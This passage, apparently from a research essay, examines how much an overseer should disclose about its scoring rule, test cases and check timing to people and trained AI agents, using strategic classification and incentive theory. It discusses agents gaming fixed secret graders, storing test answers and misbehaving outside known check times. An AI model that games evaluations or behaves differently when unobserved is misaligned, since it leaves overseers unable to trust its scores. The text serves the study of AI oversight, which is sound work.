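Secrecy can sometimes increase accuracy, because people's wrong guesses about the criterion can happen to cancel out its flaws. A lender that could predict those guesses could also adjust for them. The lender in these experiments assumed that applicants would respond as if they knew the criterion, so when it kept the criterion secret, it could no longer predict what they would do.

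### Disclosing part of the criterion

As in the patrol example, an overseer may do best by disclosing only part of the truth. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people start with some idea of which criteria are likely, and the overseer can announce a set of criteria that includes the real one. The best announcement is never worse for the overseer than full disclosure, because the overseer can always announce the real criterion alone. The paper also gives examples in which a larger set is strictly better, even when the overseer has chosen the criterion that works best under full disclosure.

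In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) instead assume that people attach no probabilities to the criteria and prepare for the worst case. In their example, a firm tells job applicants that the interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but doesn't say which. Applicants who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both. This favours those who are already good at both, since others may find the preparation too much work.

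In general, the best set includes more than the real criterion but not every possible one. Each added criterion makes it harder for people to be sure of passing. This helps the overseer if it mainly discourages unqualified people, but hurts if it mainly discourages qualified ones.

Without limits, the overseer could announce a criterion together with its exact opposite. Nobody can satisfy both, so nobody would change anything. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator that restricts which sets of criteria the overseer may announce. They also measure the burden on qualified people of making sure they are accepted. Adding criteria to a given set can never lower this burden. But allowing the overseer more ambiguity doesn't necessarily raise it, because the overseer may then choose a different criterion.

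### Keeping a secret from a learner

Even people can uncover a secret scoring rule if it stays fixed. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer a German credit score. The same grader may score a model millions of times during training, and training reinforces whatever happens to score well.

Suppose the patrol is always on the seventh stretch, the location is secret and the fine is 150. A driver who only knows the odds never speeds and never finds out that the other nine stretches are unpatrolled. A reinforcement learner tries speeding everywhere, loses points only on the seventh stretch, and ends up speeding on the other nine, as if the police had announced the location. If the patrol instead moves at random before every trip, the learner loses 5 points on average by speeding on any stretch, and it learns to obey the limit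 everywhere. The police could announce this arrangement without weakening it, as long as nobody can predict where the patrol will be next.

The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for checks that keep changing than for a fixed rule. An overseer can also protect a fixed secret by keeping it out of the reward, as with telemetry. Some of the secret can still leak into later models, though, if developers use the records to decide which models to keep.

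Other assumptions change when the agent is a trained model. Rauba and colleagues argue for explaining the behaviour of language-model agents with economic tools developed for people. In one of their examples, a mine owner who can't observe an employee's effort offers a bonus for finding gold. The employee understands the offer and can respond immediately, whereas a model in training may respond only after many attempts have changed its policy.

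This makes rare inspections less useful than they are in Holmström's model. Inspecting one trip in 1,000 on each stretch, with a fine of 15,000, gives the same expected fine of 15. But a learner that speeds on one stretch for 500 trips has a 61% chance of never being fined there, and until it is fined, it experiences only the gain of 10. More frequent inspections with smaller fines would teach it faster.

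Another difference is that ordinary reinforcement learning is not risk-averse, because it maximises average reward. In the two-task model, the random formulas would average out, and the agent would do only the easier task. The overseer doesn't have to give the agent extra reward for taking risks, but random rewards still make it harder to learn which actions work.

On the other hand, the overseer of a trained model doesn't need a simple formula. It could openly set the reward equal to the lower of the two task scores. An agent then gains nothing by improving only its better score, so it has a reason to work on both tasks even when it knows how it is scored. The agent might still game the individual scores, and held-out tests could help counter that.

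Even if secrecy works during training, it may stop working after deployment, when a model's wrong beliefs about who is watching can go uncorrected.

### The rule, the facts and the timing

An overseer can separately disclose its rule, the facts it uses, and when it checks. The agent needs some of these facts, such as a guest's age, to obey the rule, while others, such as the test cases, only help it pass a test.

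| What the overseer discloses | Effect on learning | Effect on gaming | Effect on fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | An agent that understands it can obey from the start | The agent can look for loopholes in the wording | The agent knows the standard by which the overseer judges it |
| Facts needed to obey | The agent can choose correctly in each case | Little, unless the agent can change or misreport the facts | Fewer people suffer from the agent's ignorance |
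| The test cases | Scores rise faster, perhaps without the agent learning the task | The agent can store the answers | Agents that have seen the cases have an advantage over others |
| The times of checks | The agent learns how to behave during checks | The agent can misbehave at other times | Those who know the times can avoid penalties that others get |

This suggests disclosing the rule and the facts needed to obey it, while keeping the test cases and the timing of checks unpredictable. A coding agent that must identify leap years should know the full rule, including the exception for century years, but not which years the hidden tests contain. The party robot should know that minors may not have alcohol and should have some way to tell who is a minor.

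The overseer may have good reasons, such as the guests' privacy, to withhold even necessary facts. It can then disclose partial information, such as the automaton state of a restraining bolt, or an action mask if it accepts that the mask may reveal the withheld fact.

Disclosing a rule is most useful when the agent will follow the rule once it understands it, as most models did with the clear bans in the experiment on terminal tasks. If the agent looks for loopholes, the overseer can state a broad purpose along with specific bans. Ederer and colleagues note that courts often prefer somewhat vague standards to specific rules for a similar reason. A broad standard is harder to get around, but it leaves the agent less certain about what it may do and gives the overseer more discretion in judging the agent.

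An overseer may still want to withhold a rule to find out what an agent does without being told. This is a reasonable test, but if the agent does badly, it may not have known what the overseer wanted, or it may have known and not cared. Repeating the test with the rule disclosed helps to distinguish these explanations. If the agent then behaves well, it may not have known the rule before. If it still misbehaves, ignorance is no longer a likely explanation.
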